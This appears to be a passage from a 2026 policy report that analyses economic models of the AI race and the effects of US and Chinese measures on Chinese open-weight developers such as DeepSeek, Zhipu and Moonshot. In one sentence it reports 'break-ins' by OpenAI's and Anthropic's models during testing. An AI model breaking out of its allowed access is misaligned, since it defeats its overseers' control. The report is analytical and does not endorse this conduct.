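The accord could still make the race less dangerous if it led to more safety work. Suppose every lab raised safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs would respond by racing harder, taking computing power away from customers to raise research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same share of computing power for safety, the risk would be 4.1%.

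A fall of 21 points is more than one lab achieves by nearly stopping, so more safety work is worthwhile even in a race. But the accord sets no minimum share of computing power for safety. The model cannot show whether auditors would persuade a lab to devote five times as much computing power to safety.

Like a common rule, immediate publication would slow the labs to the same pace. If every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the work it added. Gan treats this as an ideal. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and whatever they do publish also reaches foreign competitors.

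### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Both figures are judgments, and the results depend heavily on them. Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value a month needs before a racing lab accepts delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
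| The same, as a multiple of the common rule's 0.25% | 33 | 6.9 |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction in risk from a common rule | 69 points | 21 points |

At the lower risk of 25%, the prize also explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule. Its share depends on whether one removes the prize from the model before or after the neglected danger, but the average over both orders falls from 65% to 44%. Gan gives the results for one lab's restraint only at the higher risk. They would presumably be smaller at the lower risk, where there is less to gain.

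If a full-speed takeoff carries a risk below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes the labs choose 50% research, because discounting and the neglected danger are enough to push them past that level. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. Someone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff carries a 10% risk cannot use the model's figures. The same problem arises if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months.

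The model holds safety spending fixed, so it can't show whether rivals would cut it to exploit a competitor's absence, which is one of the main worries about restraining a single lab. It has no prices, so it leaves out the cost to customers if labs that agree to slow down also stop competing on price. It also has no foreign rivals. A rule that bound every American lab but not an equally capable foreign one would lose part of its benefit, as happens when one domestic lab slows alone. The labs in the model are identical, so it makes no difference which one the government restrains, but in practice it would matter a great deal whether that lab was the leader or the most careful.

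### Models in which labs react to each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a speed once and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or stop at any moment and can see each other's progress. They assume that safety knowledge advances at a steady rate and that disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI model gets ahead of it.

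Whether the firms can sustain a safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they cannot. If it is high, firms no longer gain from racing regardless of what their rival does, and a safe pace can hold. In between, the firms may race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. The danger is low below (1−g)(α−β) and high above (1−g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

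The worked example sets g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, between the two. Two firms that start level and both keep to the safe pace each earn 0.40 for every unit of their initial profit rate, compared with 0.345 if they race. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced. In this middle range, a government might only need to get both firms to slow down at the same time. Neither would then gain by speeding up again, as long as it expected the other to do the same in response.

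In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable AI model, so capping a firm that is behind would achieve nothing, and capping the leader would help only until its rival caught up. In Gan's model, every lab adds danger of its own, so slowing any of them helps. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing in July fit Gan's assumption better, since each lab had its own accident. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more natural for a danger that arises only at some new level of capability.

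The two models also differ on what outside evaluators can do. When a firm can hide a new model until release, it may build up a lead before its rival notices, so the safe pace is harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the time before the rival finds out. The accord's auditors might then help slow the race, but only if they told companies how far their rivals had got, which the accord does not require.

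*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can't restart development once they stop. When the danger is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did, but neither wants to go first. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time. If each finds out only after a delay, they may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop.

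This may be the best theoretical argument for acting against one firm, though the paper does not make it. A public, permanent order would settle which firm stops first, and its rival would then choose to stop too once the danger outweighed the profit from continuing. Until then, the rival would continue alone. A temporary order like Commerce's would not have this effect.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety, a division that Gan holds fixed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) Splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off on average. Dziuda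 explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

They are more optimistic than Gan about one firm's restraint. If a company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down in response to a large restraint, but only partway, so the two models disagree mainly about small restraints and small prizes. A government order could make a company's caution more believable than its own promise would. But if the order works by taking away computing power, the lab may cut its safety work along with its research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on the number of firms. With few competitors,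 a firm with more resources can be the safer one.

Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and giving them enough support to pursue safety as well as speed. Ferguson's objection to moat-digging would apply to such a policy. The model doesn't resolve that objection because it covers the risk of catastrophe, not the prices a protected group of firms would charge. But under the model, a lab could want common rules out of self-interest without hoping to shut out newcomers.

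### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that the people in charge calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. It paired participants recruited online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency.

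Unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The other findings are weaker evidence because they come from unplanned analyses. A rival's behaviour mattered most. In the simpler versions of the analysis, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing it next. The method registered in advance showed an effect in the same direction, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

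The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). Leaving out players' first-round choices made it insignificant (p = 0.113), and in the simplest version the effect was weak and in the opposite direction. If the effect is real, a lab that a government had held back might take more risks to catch up once the restriction ended.

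A short online game is also very different from a company's decision-making. The players risked only their own winnings, while a real catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public, and no authority restrained one player but not the other. The better-supported result is that players tended to copy their rival's last move. This is more encouraging for a lab that slows down alone, because players were more likely to play Safe when their rival had just done so.

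## Chinese and open-weight developers as gainers and as targets, 2025 to December 2026

American officials often justify their AI policy by citing the race with China, which economic models of restraint mostly leave out. Government action can help either side in that race. Customers may turn to Chinese developers when Washington restricts an American lab, since Chinese open-weight models keep working whatever Washington orders, and American labs may gain business when governments restrict Chinese developers.

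### The 2025 measures against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost less than $6 million to train, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). Italy's Garante blocked the company's chatbot that month. The US Navy also banned it, as did the Pentagon after finding employees using it on work computers, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic*.

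In April 2025 a House committee called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models (Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*). That June, members of both parties proposed a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies (The Washington Times, 2025). A Department of Homeland Security order now excludes DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

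Most of these bans named only DeepSeek, although one of the main worries, that user data would be stored on Chinese servers and subject to Chinese law, applies to any chatbot run from China. India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, according to a Reuters article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

It is hard to tell how much the bans hurt DeepSeek. They covered its chatbot and government devices, but anyone could still download the model and run it without sending data to China. In one week of October 2026, a single DeepSeek model processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, nearly a quarter of the platform's traffic, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The bans did not stop DeepSeek's growth, though it might have grown faster without them.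 Rivals probably gained little, because the banned product was a free chatbot.

### Did Washington treat DeepSeek better than Anthropic?

When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in February 2026, DeepSeek had not been designated a supply-chain risk. Axios argued that by punishing a leading American lab for its safety standards, the government was helping cheaper Chinese competitors with fewer limits. Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that a White House serious about AI leadership "wouldn't try to kneecap a top frontier lab".

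The complaint is fair about contractors, because the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek covered its own staff, while the designation of Anthropic also bound contractors. It is less fair about the military itself, which could not use DeepSeek or, once the phase-out ended, Claude.

The evidence that DeepSeek gained is thin. Its US downloads rose 20% in a day after OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, when people were deleting ChatGPT in protest, but Claude's downloads rose far more that weekend. Consumers who tried DeepSeek could still use Claude, so the rise hardly shows that the government drove Anthropic's customers to a Chinese developer.

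American companies had also been adopting Chinese models well before the exclusion. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest such group on Hugging Face. Grogan concludes that the designation sped up a move to open models already under way. That seems right, though Grogan relies more on argument than on measurement.

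### Buyers look for a fallback

The Commerce order of 12 June gave customers a more direct reason to worry, because they lost a product overnight. Kahn wrote in early July that the order had made potential customers, especially in Europe, doubt whether they could rely on American frontier models for anything essential. In the United States, too, many more companies were discussing open models.

*Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (Prospect, 2026) argued that the order had strengthened the case for countries to build their own AI, and that they would probably build it on Chinese code. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, but an American company that adopts one risks its reputation and a future US ban. A European buyer that adopts one to depend less on Washington may end up depending on Beijing for the next version.

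The companies known to have switched mostly cite price. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and halved its AI costs, according to OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026).

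### Developer traffic around the order

On 13 September Chinese models completed their 20th straight week ahead of American ones in call volume on OpenRouter, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The run began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the Commerce order, so the order cannot have started it. The order may have widened the lead, but the weekly figures are poor evidence of whether it did.

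Sources disagree about Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic. The Decoder reports over 30% every week from 8 February, compared with an average of 11% in 2025, while Global Times reports 6% to 13% for February. Both cite the American broadcaster CNBC.

The totals also fluctuate. In the week of 5 to 11 October, Chinese models' traffic reportedly rose 51% and American models' 17%, while traffic on the whole platform rose less than 4%. All three figures can be true only if other traffic fell sharply or the national totals cover a changing list of popular models. A shift of a few percentage points in June could not be detected in such data, so there is no reliable number for how much traffic the order moved.

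Token share is also a poor measure of revenue. In the first week of July, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models were Chinese, and Anthropic's share of tokens had fallen to 13.3%, from 29.1% a year earlier, according to OhmyNews. Yet Anthropic still received more than half of the spending. When a customer outside China uses an open Chinese model, the company hosting it often keeps the payment, so the developer may gain a user without earning any money.

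### Zhipu's shares

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, seemed to gain more than any other Chinese developer. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and released its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June, the day after the Commerce order. Zhipu's founder used the moment to lament the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models", according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

| June 2026 | Zhipu's shares | Other news |
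|---|---|---|
| 15th, the first trading day after the order | Up 33%, and 48% at the day's peak | GLM-5.2 had come out on the 13th; JPMorgan raised its target price from HK$950 to HK$1,400 |
| 17th and 18th | Up a further 42% | Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights |
| 22nd | Up as much as 42% during the day, to HK$2,980 | GLM-5.2 ranked second on a coding leaderboard, behind only Claude Fable 5 |

Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion, on the 22nd (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). At their peak, the shares were worth more than 25 times their January offer price. Toyo Keizai's *｢中国版アンソロピック｣智譜AIの時価総額20兆円超えは妥当なのか* (2026) attributes the rise to both the new model and the suspension of Fable, which left GLM-5.2 as the highest-ranked model developers could use on that leaderboard. The leaderboard covers only front-end web development,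 so GLM-5.2 may not be the best model available for other tasks.

The two causes are nearly impossible to separate. Zhipu's close rival MiniMax fell by up to 4.8% on 15 June, but this is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the order to help Chinese developers in general, because JPMorgan had downgraded MiniMax the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Zhipu shares soar 48% after JPMorgan picks Chinese firm as AI winner*. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether the rally reflected a real technological shift or the small number of Zhipu shares available to trade. Zhipu's share price on 1 July, when Fable returned, would be a fairer test, but the stock is so volatile that only a very large move would be informative.

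Zhipu could still make a lasting gain from a temporary rise in its share price. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 24 June the company was considering a multibillion-dollar share sale. At a valuation of $128 billion, selling new shares worth 5% of the company would raise about $6.4 billion, which Zhipu could keep even if the price later fell.

### American companies that use Chinese models

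In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems. Demand exceeded the company's computing power, so it paused new subscriptions, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute*. American officials considered cutting off access to Chinese models. Uren (2026) thought in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to deal with.

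Kimi K3's licence made a US ban easier to enforce. Anyone can download the model for internal use, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to it. Graham and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that this requirement covers almost every cloud provider. The US government can easily forbid American cloud companies from signing these agreements, whereas it would struggle to stop people from copying the model.

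On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere had built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

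In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The figure excludes use by companies that run the models on their own machines.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations included barring Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, ending the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them, and strengthening American alternatives. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen had acknowledged that Chinese models could offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

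The chairmen's case rests partly on dangers that ordinary security tests might miss. Uren found this argument "handwavy", since any AI system could have hidden flaws, and noted that DoorDash already treated the models' output as untrusted. The chairmen's argument about dependence is stronger. If Chinese developers keep prices low until American companies have built their products on Chinese models, Beijing could later use that dependence against them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) opposed both banning the models and ignoring their risks. It wanted the government to gather evidence on the risks and act directly against Chinese developers.

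### Who would gain from a ban, and who would pay

Also barring private use of Chinese models would go far beyond the chairmen's proposals. The cost to customers would depend on how much cheaper the Chinese models are, and estimates vary widely. If a company moved to American models and kept its usage the same, a monthly bill of $1 million would rise as follows.

| Estimate | New bill |
|---|---|
| Chinese models 60% cheaper (The Decoder, low end) | $2.5 million |
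| GLM-5.2 at a fifth of the cost (R Street Institute) | $5 million |
| Chinese models 90% cheaper (The Decoder, high end) | $10 million |
| American models up to 30 times dearer (House report) | $30 million |

Few companies would pay the figures at the bottom. Most would use less AI or choose a cheap American model, so developers with good inexpensive models, such as Google with its Flash range and OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Luna, would get much of the diverted work. American makers of open-weight models, such as Reflection, would lose their toughest competitors. Anthropic's direct gain would probably be smaller, because it earns most from customers who already pay for quality, but a ban would also help it by hurting Anysphere, whose Cursor competes with Claude Code.

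According to The Edge Singapore, nearly free Chinese models cut into revenue that American labs want to protect because they need it to pay for data centres and staff. But restrictions on those models would also hurt American cloud companies, which earn fees by hosting them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to the businesses that run open-source models, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used".

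### The licence rule of 19 November

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese developers' access to computing power rather than their sales. Chinese companies cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they had been renting them in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence to supply a company headquartered in China with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Operators already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the department will decide on applications case by case.

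Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, an unnamed source told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the next release would normally come around January 2027. The source expected K4 around mid-2027. That is a worst case, since Moonshot may get some licences and has been looking for computing power in Europe.

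The rule covers every company based in China but would hurt some more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres. Zhipu had adapted GLM-5.2 to Chinese-made chips, although its next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late. A Chinese rival with enough chips at home could therefore gain from Moonshot's delay.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also been blocking distillation themselves, and people close to Moonshot and Zhipu said this had slowed both companies before the rule took effect. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to access, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's instead. Blocking copying at some labs thus also diverts it to rivals with weaker defences. Moonshot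 has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

American developers would gain over the next year if Chinese releases slow down, but a business happy with Kimi K3 can keep running it.

### Beijing's draft controls

China may also limit what its developers send abroad. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI, including open-weight models. On 16 October, Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order on Fable and Mythos, by contrast, treated foreigners' online access as an export.

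Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Chinese open-weight developers would therefore keep much of their advantage with foreign buyers, as long as officials grant the licences quickly. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

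If a European company chose a Chinese model because Washington might cut off an American one, the exemption protects the copy it has, but future upgrades would presumably need Beijing's approval.

### Would restraint at home lose the race?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that slowing American labs would give China the lead. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Labs have made the argument too. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values", though by September 2026 he wanted a coordinated pace for frontier development.

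Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it works only if a lead gained through speed will last, safety rules slow companies down a lot, and racing without those rules makes a country safer.

The first assumption looks weak. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Prospect quotes, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In May, however, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, put Chinese models about eight months behind. Both findings can be right, because a few points on a test may take months to gain.

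An eight-month lead is too short to justify giving up safeguards permanently, but it also makes a long pause harder to defend. If American labs stopped advancing for a year and Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would disappear within the year. Whether that happened would depend mainly on how fast Chinese labs could advance on their own. To the extent that they learn from American models and rent American chips, they would slow down too, and limits on distillation and overseas computing would give the American labs more time.

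Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes largely from environmental regulation, where research has found only small effects on competitiveness. Evidence from industries such as car manufacturing is an imperfect guide to the AI market, where the leading product changes every few months. However, Abiri defends well-designed rules and argues that clear ones reduce uncertainty for companies. That argument counts against private letters with a 90-minute deadline as much as against deregulation.

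On the third, Abiri argues that removing safeguards would give adversaries better tools for disinformation and put biological weapons within more people's reach. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters and train away its refusals, as Kahn points out, so strict safeguards on American models protect the public only until an open model has the same abilities. That delay is still useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, which was the purpose of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos.

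The race argument is weakest against brief actions like the Commerce order. Chinese models were already gaining users through their low prices, and eighteen days reduced the American labs' eight-month lead only slightly. The argument would be much stronger against an order that stopped one American lab's research for a year while Chinese labs carried on, although that lab's American rivals would probably overtake it first.
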